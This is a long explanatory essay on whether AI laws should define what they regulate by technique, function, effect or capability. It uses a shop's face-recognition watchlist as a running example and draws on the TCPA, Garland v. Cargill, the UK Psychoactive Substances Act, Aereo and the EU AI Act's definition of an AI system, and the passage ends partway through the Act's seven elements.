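# Defining Regulated AI Capabilities by Effect Rather Than by Technique

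## What a legal definition does and what it can be keyed to

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties and bans on certain systems, and each law's definition determines which ones. For example, a shop might use a camera over its door and software that compares every face with a list of people the shop has banned, alerts a guard to any match, and deletes everyone else's data within milliseconds. Whether that system is regulated depends on how the law defines the systems it covers.

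Whether a law covers the shop's camera depends on the wording of the law's scope definition and exemptions, as well as on the facts about the camera. A statute on automated decisions might not cover the shop, because a guard decides whom to stop, while a statute on biometric data (data drawn from a bodily trait such as the face or voice) might cover it from the first customer. A scope definition sets which systems the law applies to, and the law imposes no duties for a system outside that definition, whatever the system does to people. An exemption releases systems within the definition from some or all of the duties.

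A definition is under-inclusive when it misses systems that cause the harm the legislature wanted to prevent, and over-inclusive when it covers systems that do not cause that harm. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, O'Shaughnessy (2022) describes how fear of over-inclusion stalled a task force that the New York City Council set up in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems needed oversight.

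Under-inclusive definitions tend to miss simple software. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) relays a warning that if public registers of government algorithms use a definition that excludes rule-based automation, they will also omit deterministic scoring and eligibility systems, some of which are risky. O'Shaughnessy's example is the formula British regulators used to calculate school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams. It relied on decades-old statistics but raised the bias problems people associate with complex AI, and senior civil servants resigned over it.

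Whether a definition is too wide or too narrow depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If the shop rule exists to prevent wrongful ejections, a definition that covers only systems leading to ejections is about right. If it exists so that people can buy paint without a machine checking who they are, the same definition leaves out nearly everyone the rule should protect.

### How the shop's system works

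The account below follows the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US scientific advisory body, except where another source appears.

1. The software detects a face in the video frame, then rotates, crops and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels.
2. A neural network turns that small picture into a biometric template, a string of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar strings and photographs of two people give dissimilar ones. A template is not an unbreakable code: with some difficulty, an engineer can turn it back into something resembling the face, and it can leak other facts, such as the person's sex.
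3. The software compares the template with those on the watchlist, which the shop made earlier from photographs of banned people, and computes a similarity score for each pair. The scores have no common scale. One developer's run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000, and none of them is a probability.
4. If a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert, and a member of staff compares the two pictures and decides what to do. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the list and wrongly flags more of the people who are not, as the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains.
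5. The system deletes the data of everyone who set off no alert. Police systems in Britain do so immediately, according to the same guide, and in the system that the Australian hardware chain Bunnings ran it took 4.17 milliseconds on average, according to Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

The dividing line in the last step is the alert, not the ban. A customer who resembles somebody on the list stays in the system, at least until a member of staff corrects the mistake. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a glossary for police in England and Wales, illustrates a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent with the example of one wrong alert for every 1,000 people who pass. At that rate, a shop with 5,000 visitors a day would flag five innocent people. Good systems make fewer mistakes. In 2023, testers of the algorithm used by two British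 police forces put the chance of a wrong match at 1 in 6,000 at worst, with 10,000 pictures on the watchlist.

The phrase "within milliseconds" also needs a starting point. Accurate algorithms take between a tenth of a second and several seconds to compute a template on an ordinary server processor, though graphics chips and lighter algorithms are faster. A supplier's deletion time may therefore be counted only from the end of the comparison.

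The shop's search is what engineers call identification, or one-to-many matching. A phone that unlocks for its owner takes the same first steps but makes a single comparison, which they call verification.

### Five ways to write the rule

A drafter who wants to cover the shop can key the definition to any of five things, each of which produces a different rule.

- Technique: "This Act applies to any system that uses a neural network to compare faces."
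- Input data: "This Act applies to any system that computes biometric templates."
- Function: "This Act applies to any system that identifies people in premises open to the public by comparing them with a watchlist."
- Effect: "This Act applies to any system whose output leads staff to refuse, remove or question a person in premises open to the public."
- Capability: "This Act applies to any system that can identify a person from an image of the face, whether or not anyone uses it to do so."

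A definition based on technique is the easiest kind to check, but it is also the most likely to stop covering a product when the technology changes. Face matching has already changed technique several times. In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe's team had people mark landmarks on a photograph by hand, and the computer compared 20 distances between them. Later methods used all the pixels. In 2014 researchers at Facebook showed how well deep neural networks could match faces, and over the next decade suppliers largely replaced their older methods. If a 1990 statute had defined face recognition as measuring distances between features, it would no longer cover most of the industry, even if no supplier had tried to evade it. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, still starts by describing software that examines the "placement of an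 individual's facial features", which fits Bledsoe's system better than a current one. Dahlke's *A.I. go by many names* (2024) gives the similar example of light bulbs, whose makers replaced the filament with a chip without changing the bulb's purpose.

An input-based definition covers the shop as soon as its software computes a template, whatever the shop then does with it. It also covers every phone that unlocks by face, but misses a camera that tracks shoppers by their coats and bags. People then argue about whether the template counts as biometric data, and whether it counts if it exists for only a few milliseconds.

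Because the rule is keyed to function, it applies however the supplier builds the software. It does not cover cameras that guess customers' age or mood without identifying anyone, and the legislature may or may not want to leave those out. The boundary is also less clear than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that vendors sometimes sell face analysis as face recognition, and that a system built to verify identity may also estimate age, gender or emotional state.

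The effect-based rule is the most closely tied to one kind of harm, and its faults follow from that. As written above, it would cover a guard who relied on a spreadsheet of banned customers, unless the drafter added and defined a word such as "automated". It does not protect the thousands of people whose faces the system checked but whom no guard stopped. A regulator must also show that the system's output led to the guard's action, and can usually do so only afterwards.

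A capability-based definition applies before anyone switches the system on, but it is broad, since software that sorts family photographs by face can also identify people. Legislatures seem to make little use of such definitions, at least for the most general systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Prohibitions there address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so, in the paper's words, "enforcement waits on harm". Some of the definitions it collected use neither criterion and instead cover a model when an authority designates it.

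*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) favors focusing on use and impact for general-purpose AI, models that can perform many different tasks. The uses of such a model have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power behind it. Regulators like those properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm. This objection to technical definitions is weaker for the shop's camera, which does only one thing.

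Real drafts key definitions to more than one thing, sometimes carelessly. The Congressional Research Service compares two bills from 2025. One, on housing, would define facial recognition to include systems that log features of the "face, head, or body" to infer emotion, associations, activities or location. The other covers "a contemporary security system" that identifies and verifies a person from an image. The word "security" could exclude a camera that recognises good customers in order to greet them, and "contemporary" invites an argument about the date. The Service itself is concerned that a ban with a broad definition could cover phone unlocking, while a narrow definition may not cover later technology.

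### Schuett's requirements

A drafter needs a standard for a good definition before choosing what to key it to. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a paper he later revised, Schuett (2019) derives six requirements from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU principle of proportionality bars action that goes beyond what its aims require. It must not be under-inclusive, because the law would then be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable, so that people can tell without expert knowledge whether a case falls under it. Schuett bases these two requirements on the EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes. A definition should also be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have, and flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes. For these last two requirements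 he cites only good legislative practice, so a court might strike down a definition for being vague but probably not for becoming outdated. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that legal wording should agree with existing technical and international vocabularies.

Schuett's main claim is that legislators should base a law's scope on the risk they want to reduce, not on the term "AI". In his view, they should define whatever causes that risk, which may be a technical approach (how the system is made), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). He scores both strategies against his list and admits that the scores are subjective.

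| Requirement | Existing definitions of "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

He objects to the term "AI" because it covers things whose risks have nothing in common. Definitions based on achieving goals include programs that play games. Others define AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself disputed. He doubts that any wording could fix this.

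One objection is that courts cope with vague words all the time. Casey and Lemley (2019), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further and argue that courts should decide case by case what counts as a robot, using functional criteria. If definitions are necessary, they want regulators to write short-lived ones. Schuett answers that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that judges would face the same problem. He grants that the choice between courts and legislators is partly a matter of legal tradition. The EU kept the term in its AI Act, though Schuett called it an "empty shell" in the 2021 proposal, where annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses mainly determined what was regulated.

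Schuett's categories do not quite match the five keys. His applications correspond to functions, but he has no separate category for input data, and he includes effects under capabilities, as the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant consequences.

Every column in his table fails on under-inclusion. He proposes combining elements, as in a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labeled examples). This reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion, because a system that fails any one condition falls outside the rule. The National Academies report that developers almost always train face matchers by supervised learning, so today that condition excludes almost nothing. But a supplier who found a way to train without labels would escape the law, even though the cameras did exactly what they did before.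 To fix under-inclusion, a drafter has to join elements with "or".

O'Shaughnessy would instead make a broad scope the default, which legislators would narrow only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms peculiar to complex algorithms. A good reason for that default is that agencies caught by a wide definition complain at hearings, as one did in New York, while people harmed by an unregulated system may have no authority to turn to, and the gap can go unnoticed for years. The drawback, which the New York episode also shows, is that a legislature that starts broad will soon be writing exemptions.

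### Exemptions keyed to an outcome

An outcome-keyed exemption applies when a stated result holds, such as the system keeping no data or influencing no decision. For the shop, it might read, "This Act does not apply to a system that keeps no data on people who match nobody on the watchlist."

The function-based rule above covers the shop's system, but the exemption removes it from the law even though the first four steps run as before. The software still checks every customer, and a false alert still sends the guard to the wrong person. The exemption is sound only if the result it names accounts for the whole harm. Deletion would deal with most of the danger of a growing store of faces being stolen or misused, but it does nothing about any danger from the check at the door, and it destroys some of the evidence.

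An inspector can see the camera, the watchlist and the alerts on the guard's phone, but usually only the operator or its supplier can see whether a server deleted a template four milliseconds after a comparison. So unless the law requires proof, the exemption takes effect on the operator's word. If the shop later changes a setting and starts keeping non-matches for a week, its system is back under the Act, and people outside may never find out.

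Australian privacy law has a different kind of exception, which depends on the operator's belief, but it shows how a legislature can limit reliance on an operator's word. Where asking for consent is impracticable, a business may collect face data without it if the business reasonably believes this is necessary to lessen a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide from Australia's privacy regulator, adds that the business must justify this belief with objective facts, even if the belief is sincere. The business must also consider whether the system would work, whether less intrusive means are available, and whether the benefit is proportionate to the loss of privacy. The exception removes only the need for consent. The business must still take reasonable steps to notify customers, keep the data accurate and protect the data,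 even if it holds the data only briefly. An exemption from the whole Act would also remove those duties, along with any duty to keep records that could be used to test the operator's claim.

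## What earlier laws show about keying a rule to technique or to effect

Courts have already tested rules keyed to technique and rules keyed to effect, and one American statute contains both kinds. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts automated calls to people who have not agreed to receive them, and lets a recipient sue for at least $500 per unlawful call. It has a technique-based clause that describes a way of generating telephone numbers and an effect-based clause that describes the voice on the line.

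### The autodialer clause

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers need the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency, to call a mobile phone in the United States "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". The Act defines the dialing system, or autodialer, as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. Marketers at the time used such generators to make up numbers, often in numerical order, and spoke to whoever answered.

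In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, interpreted "capacity" to include functions that new software could later add to the equipment. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018) because it would have made every smartphone an autodialer.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court then settled what the generator had to do. Noah Duguid kept getting text messages about logins to a Facebook account he had never opened. Facebook's system stored numbers in a database and texted them automatically, but it did not generate them. Duguid argued that the phrase about the generator applied only to the word "produce", so the Act covered any equipment that stored numbers and dialed them.

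All nine justices ruled against Duguid. Eight joined an opinion that began with grammar. A phrase at the end of a list normally modifies the whole list, and the comma before this phrase supported that reading. Congress had worried about machines that dialed emergency lines at random or tied up all the consecutive lines of one business, and a definition limited to number generators fits those harms. Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern cell phone. He also objected that generators were a "senescent technology", soon to be obsolete. The Court answered that it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology".

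The 1991 definition had some justification, because it named the method that caused one of the harms Congress had in mind. But Congress had also found that people regard automated calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, and a machine that dials from a purchased list is just as annoying. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* notes that most businesses already called from lists, so the Supreme Court's ruling was likely to end many pending cases. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, narrowed the clause further by holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves, not just the order in which a system calls the people on a list.

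### The voice clause

The Act does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay home from the state's primary. Weeks later the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the clause covers AI technologies that generate human voices. The FCC reasoned that such messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", and it made no exception for systems that vendors present as equivalent to a live agent. In 2020 it had similarly ruled that the clause covers calls made with soundboards, software that lets a human agent play recorded clips, even though the agent is present during the call. The FCC adopted the AI ruling unanimously, and no commenter opposed its conclusions.

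The word "artificial" must refer to where the sound originates, not only to what the listener hears, because nobody can hear whether a good imitation comes from a person. But the clause doesn't specify the machinery, so a tape machine, a robotic speech synthesizer of the 1990s and a neural network all fall under words that Congress has not had to change. The clause covers voices that are artificial or prerecorded, so a seller who argued that a conversational AI is not prerecorded, because it composes its answers during the call, would still have to explain why its voice is not artificial.

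How much weight the FCC's ruling carries is now less certain. Federal trial courts had mostly treated the agency's readings of the Act as binding until *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told them to interpret the statute for themselves and give the agency only "appropriate respect". The effects came quickly:

- Two trial courts reached opposite conclusions about text messages on the same day, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported.
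- In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the FCC's rule that consent to telemarketing calls must be in writing. The law firm Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* explains that the court found no such requirement in the statute's plain language.
- In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the Act's separate do-not-call provision, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), another firm, notes that the autodialer and voice clauses are unaffected.

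Lawyers disagree about whether courts will reject the AI ruling too. Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges over whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), from a blog on this litigation, says there is no viable argument that an AI-generated call is anything else. The blog's view seems stronger, because the ruling rests on the ordinary meaning of a word in the statute, which a judge can interpret without the agency, whereas the written-consent rule added a requirement the statute lacked. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit had already described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

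The clause's weakness is in its verbs. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a campaign text with an attached video of Ivanka Trump. The court accepted that the text was a "call", since its arrival intrudes on the recipient much as a ringing phone does, and that the video contained a "voice". But the Act forbids *making* or *initiating* a call using such a voice, and the recipient had to tap the video to hear it. The majority concluded that the clause covers only calls that begin with the voice. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, criticized that reading in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026). Under the majority's reading, a company might avoid the clause by having an employee say hello and then hand the call to a synthetic voice.

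The other difficulty is proof, because a recipient who sues has to allege facts suggesting that the voice was not live. TCPAWorld's *Same Message. Same Number. Same Results* (2026) describes a Kansas case in which near-identical voicemails were enough, even though some broke off mid-sentence. In *Blair v. Assurance IQ*, the court relied on tone, cadence and timing that sounded unnatural, according to the law firm Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*. Both kinds of clue disappear when software speaks naturally and varies its words from call to call. The clause still applies to the best AI voices, but the people it protects are less and less able to tell when a caller has broken it.

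The FCC has moved back toward keying its rules to technique. In August 2024 it proposed further rules for AI calls, with a definition that mentioned machine learning, predictive algorithms and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (FCC, 2024).

### Bump stocks and the trigger

US gun law also raised the question of whether to define a rule by method or by result. Since 1934, federal law has restricted machineguns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot "automatically", without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle falls outside the definition because it fires only once each time the shooter pulls the trigger.

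A bump stock replaces the part of a semiautomatic rifle that rests against the shoulder, and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the barrel forward with the other hand. Recoil throws the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the push then drives the trigger into the finger and fires the next shot. A rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 60 for an ordinary shooter pulling the trigger and 700 to 950 for a military M16. In October 2017 a gunman with such rifles killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a concert in Las Vegas. The federal firearms agency had found more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machineguns. After the shooting it reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy the bump stocks or hand them in.

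The Supreme Court struck down the order in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six to three. Justice Thomas's majority opinion read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement that fires the gun. The trigger of a rifle with a bump stock must reset before every shot, so each shot takes a new function of the trigger, and the device only shortens the time between shots. He also wrote that the rifle does not fire "automatically", since the shooter has to keep pushing with just the right force. He answered the argument that this reading made evasion easy by saying that the law still covered traditional machineguns and that a statute is not useless because it is narrower than its purpose. He added that Congress could have defined machineguns by rate of fire but had not.

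Justice Sotomayor's dissent focused on what the shooter of the same rifle does. One pull starts the firing, and steady pressure keeps it going, as with an M16. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, had explained that it meant a gun that keeps firing after a single pull. She argued that Congress restricted machineguns because they removed the need to pull a trigger rapidly, and that a bump stock removes it too. She listed other devices that courts or the agency had treated as machineguns, including a motorized fishing reel fitted inside a trigger guard, and quoted a seller who advertised bump stocks as the closest legal thing to full automatic fire.

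The majority found a weakness in her argument. A practiced shooter can get a similar rate of fire from an unmodified rifle by hooking a finger through a belt loop, and the dissent agreed that an unmodified rifle is not a machinegun, so rate of fire alone could not decide the case for her either. She answered that a bump stock automates what otherwise takes strength and skill. That is reasonable, but it concerns how the device works as well as what it does.

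Justice Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock, and that the remedy was for Congress to amend the law. Defining machineguns by rate of fire would need care, because the rate depends on the shooter. The dissent gives 60 rounds a minute for an ordinary person with an AR-15 rifle and 180 for a professional. Bills introduced after the Las Vegas shooting avoided this problem by covering devices designed to accelerate a semiautomatic rifle's fire, which compares the rifle's rate with and without the device, but none became law. Weeks after *Cargill*, a federal judge in Texas ruled that forced reset triggers, which push the trigger back against the finger after each shot, were not machineguns. In 2025 the Justice Department settled the litigation and let sales resume.

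### A British drug law written around an effect

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists drugs by chemical name or family. By the 2010s chemists were altering molecules faster than ministers could list them, and shops sold the results openly as "legal highs". The EU's drug monitoring agency counted 101 new substances in 2014. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 therefore covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has that effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state. Selling one can bring seven years in prison if the seller knows that people are likely to take it for that effect, or is reckless about whether they are. Possession for personal use is an offense only in prisons and similar institutions.

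Coffee, beer and cigarettes all meet this definition. The Act therefore exempts controlled drugs, medicinal products, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco products, caffeine, and food. It exempts controlled drugs because the 1971 Act already covers them, and the rest because Parliament did not want to ban them. The other exemptions have little to do with harm, since alcohol injures far more people than most of the substances the Act prohibits.

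Even before the definition came into force, people disagreed about whether it covered poppers, liquids whose vapor gives a brief rush and which are popular particularly among gay men. Ministers declined to exempt them, but in March 2016 the government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, concluded that no exemption was necessary. Poppers widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly, so the council considered them outside the definition. The government agreed. Then in *R v Rochester* (2018), a case about nitrous oxide, the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect was enough, which removed the ground for that advice. The ruling put the legal status of poppers, which were on sale across the country, in doubt, although neither their chemistry nor the statute had changed.

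Courts disagreed over whether the exemptions covered nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Hospitals use it as an anesthetic, caterers use it to whip cream, and partygoers inhale it from balloons. In 2017 a Crown Court judge accepted that it was a medicinal product and so exempt. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument later that year in *R v Chapman*, reasoning that hospital use does not make gas sold for parties a medicine. In November 2023, against the council's advice, the government added nitrous oxide to the 1971 Act's list of controlled drugs, seven years after Parliament had adopted an effect-based law to avoid relying on such lists.

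Prosecutors also have to prove the effect. The council had warned in 2015 that only human experience can show conclusively that a substance is psychoactive, and such evidence is rarely on record for a new drug. Laboratories instead test whether the substance acts on particular receptors in cells, as a proxy for the effect the Act describes.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sale had largely ended, with hundreds of shops closed or no longer selling the substances, and that use had fallen among adults generally. But street dealers had taken over much of the remaining trade, and homeless people and prisoners were still using the substances, particularly synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and can be far stronger. The review mostly compared conditions before and after the Act, so it does not show how much of the change the Act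 caused. The end of shop sales is the easiest change to credit to the Act, because shops are easy to inspect and their owners have something to lose.

### How the Supreme Court treated Aereo's antennas

*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) is the case in which the US Supreme Court was most willing to look past a technical design. American copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to perform a work publicly, which includes transmitting it to the public "by means of any device or process". Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet and paid the broadcasters nothing. When a subscriber chose a program, Aereo's equipment did the following:

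1. It assigned the subscriber one of thousands of dime-sized antennas, which nobody else used at that moment, and tuned it to the channel.
2. It saved a copy of the program in that subscriber's own folder.
3. It streamed the program from that copy, a few seconds behind the broadcast.

Aereo argued that its service made thousands of private transmissions and no public one. It based this theory on a 2008 case in which the federal appeals court in New York approved a remote video recorder from the cable company Cablevision because each transmission came from one subscriber's own copy. Aereo built its system to fit that judgment. The same court ruled for Aereo, but Judge Denny Chin, in dissent, called the system "a Rube Goldberg-like contrivance."

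The Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters, six to three. It had held in 1968 and 1974 that cable systems did not perform the programs they relayed, and Congress rewrote the statute in 1976 to reverse those decisions. Justice Breyer found that Aereo closely resembled the cable systems Congress had in mind, and that its separate antennas and copies made no difference that a viewer or a broadcaster would notice. He added that the Court was not deciding how the law applied to cloud storage or remote recorders. Justice Scalia's dissent called this reasoning "guilt by resemblance". He argued that the subscriber performed the program by choosing it, and that if this left a loophole, Congress should close it.

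The ruling that Aereo infringed copyright rested on its resemblance to a cable system, so the company then asked for the license that the statute gives cable systems. The Copyright Office refused, a trial judge barred most of the service, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

Breyer and Thomas reached opposite results partly because they were interpreting different texts. "Any device or process" encourages a court to disregard the machinery, while "a single function of the trigger" directs its attention to one part of it. Congress had also shown in 1976 how it wanted the law to treat a service like Aereo's, but it had given no comparable guidance on bump stocks. The judges' attitudes also mattered. Thomas and Alito joined Scalia's dissent in *Aereo* in 2014 and were in the *Cargill* majority ten years later.

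### The argument over technology neutrality

Lawyers discuss this choice as a question of technology neutrality, the principle that a rule should not favour or depend on one technical means of reaching a result. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, shows that people invoke the principle for different reasons. Some want the law to treat online and offline conduct alike, some want it to give no technology an advantage over its rivals, and others want statutes that last. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, distinguishes three degrees of neutrality. A rule may apply in the same way whatever the technology, which he calls technology indifference. It may apply to one technology but treat all versions of it alike, or it may fit one version best while leaving others able to adapt and comply. The British drug law is technology-indifferent because it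 applies whatever a drug's chemistry, while a rule for "face recognition software" would be neutral only among makers of that software.

The voice clause is good evidence that a rule keyed to effect can last, since it covered AI speech 33 years after it was enacted. Aereo supports the case for equal treatment, because the company's cable rivals operated under a licensing system and it did not.

The same cases also show the objections to neutral wording. Because it is general, it leaves people unsure where they stand, as sellers of poppers found. Aereo's engineers had little notice, since they had followed an appeals court's judgment and lost anyway. Someone, usually a court, also has to apply the general words to each new machine. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, criticizes the principle in copyright law partly on this ground. Legislators cannot weigh the costs and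 benefits of a technology they have not imagined, so a neutral statute leaves the weighing to judges. Koops suggests a compromise in which the statute stays general and lower-level rules, which officials can revise more easily, deal with particular technologies.

Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, goes furthest, arguing that obsolescence is useful. When a statute names a technology and the technology changes, the legislature has to reconsider the subject, much as if the law had an expiry date. A technology-neutral statute applies an old compromise to new circumstances, in which it may mean something quite different.

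But legislatures often do not revisit their laws. Bills on bump stocks stalled for years before *Cargill*, and Congress has not changed the autodialer definition since *Duguid*. Ohm's argument works better in his own field, police surveillance. Police who are authorized to intercept one kind of communication lack that power over newer kinds until the legislature acts, whereas a business restricted by a statute gains from the delay. So the case for naming a technique is fairly strong in a law that authorizes police cameras and weak in one that restricts cameras in shops.

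### What each law tells a drafter

The autodialer clause suggests that a definition should name a technique only as an example, if at all. If the supplier of the shop's camera replaces its neural network with something else, the camera is still covered by "a system that compares faces, including by means of a neural network", but not by "a system that compares faces using a neural network". The case also depended partly on a comma, and a drafter can avoid that problem by giving each condition its own numbered line and stating which words it limits.

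The voice clause shows why a law should describe the output and join the alternatives with "or". Drafters also need to choose verbs carefully. A camera law that covers "admitting customers by face recognition" might miss a shop that lets everyone in and checks their faces at the till, so it would be safer to cover face recognition "at any time while the person is on the premises". Where the people affected cannot detect the system, the law has to make the operator disclose it or keep records, because those people will have no evidence of their own.

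*Cargill* shows the risk of using words such as "automatically" in a definition. Suppose the Act covers systems that check faces automatically. A supplier could have the guard press a button for each customer, then argue that a person starts every comparison. If the harm lies in the number of people checked, the definition can state that number, as in "a system that compares the faces of more than 100 people a day, whether or not a person starts each comparison". The figure is arbitrary, and a shop may stay just below it, but an inspector can check whether a shop has exceeded it.

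The drug law shows that a drafter should specify how directly the effect must follow. A rule on systems "whose output leads staff to refuse, remove or question a person" should say whether it covers software that only lowers a customer's score, when a different program later alerts the guard. The Act should also name the test for proving the effect. Its exemptions should refer to the use, as the Court of Appeal had to do with nitrous oxide, because the same matching software may unlock a phone or search a crowd.

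Aereo lost because the Court could compare its service with cable systems. A drafter can write that kind of comparison into the text by covering any arrangement that gives the operator substantially the same result as a listed system. The text can also list what it excludes, which Breyer left for later cases to decide. Judges may read such a clause more narrowly if violating it is a crime. The appeals court in *Cargill* relied on the rule that ambiguity in a criminal statute favors the accused, so a drafter who wants the clause read broadly may do better to attach civil penalties.

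## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The definition of "AI system" in the European Union's AI Act originally relied on a list of techniques. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that uses a technique from Annex I and can generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people set. The annex listed machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists; and statistical approaches, together with search and optimization methods. The Commission could have updated the annex to cover new techniques without a new law.

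In *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, Glauner (2021) pointed out that under the third entry, software that computes the mean of some numbers would count as AI because it uses a statistical procedure. Glauner also noted that the draft covered only software, so it missed AI built directly into hardware.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who advised on the Act, worried more that the definition would be too narrow. In a March 2022 essay for *Wired*, summarized in Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she argued for a simple, broad definition. She objected to calls to limit AI to "complex" machine learning because that could leave systems without oversight. She also warned that a badly drawn definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system."

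### How the text changed

Member state governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, wanted a clearer line between AI and what they called classical software. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) therefore covered only systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to achieve their objectives. It deleted the annex and the Commission's power to rewrite it, so the Commission could only specify and update techniques within those two categories.

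The text no longer listed statistical approaches separately, but this changed less than it might seem, because a recital gave logistic regression as an example of machine learning. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Another recital said that a system running on rules "defined solely by natural persons" was not AI.

Conservative groups in the European Parliament favored a narrower definition and left-of-center politicians a broader one, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. In March 2023 the negotiators settled on wording close to that of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine tune their position ahead of a vote* reports that several political groups and sectoral organizations had asked for this. The reasons given in the draft were legal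 certainty, harmonization and wide acceptance.

The Parliament's version covered machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and can generate outputs that influence their surroundings. It had no list of techniques and did not include the word "infers". Its wording could have made it the widest version of all, because most programs run on their own and produce some output, although eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks*, a bulletin from a German internet industry association, described it as a narrowing.

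The political deal of December 2023 adopted the main elements of the OECD definition, as CEPA, a think tank, noted at the time. By then the OECD had revised its definition to include the verb "infers", which the Council's version also contained. The final Article 3(1) combines that verb with the structure of the Parliament's definition, and the techniques remain only in recital 12.

### The seven elements

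The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. Most of these elements exclude little, since even an ordinary payroll program, which would not usually be called AI, meets them.

1. The system is "machine-based". Anything that computes qualifies, and the Commission includes quantum and even biological computers.
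2. It is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This excludes only systems that a person operates entirely by hand. A clerk may type in the hours, but the payroll program works out the wage by itself, which seems to be enough.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning in use. Because of the word "may", this element excludes nothing.
4. It works "for explicit or implicit objectives". Paying the right wage is an objective. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states for it.
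5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The list is open, and a wage figure is close to a decision.
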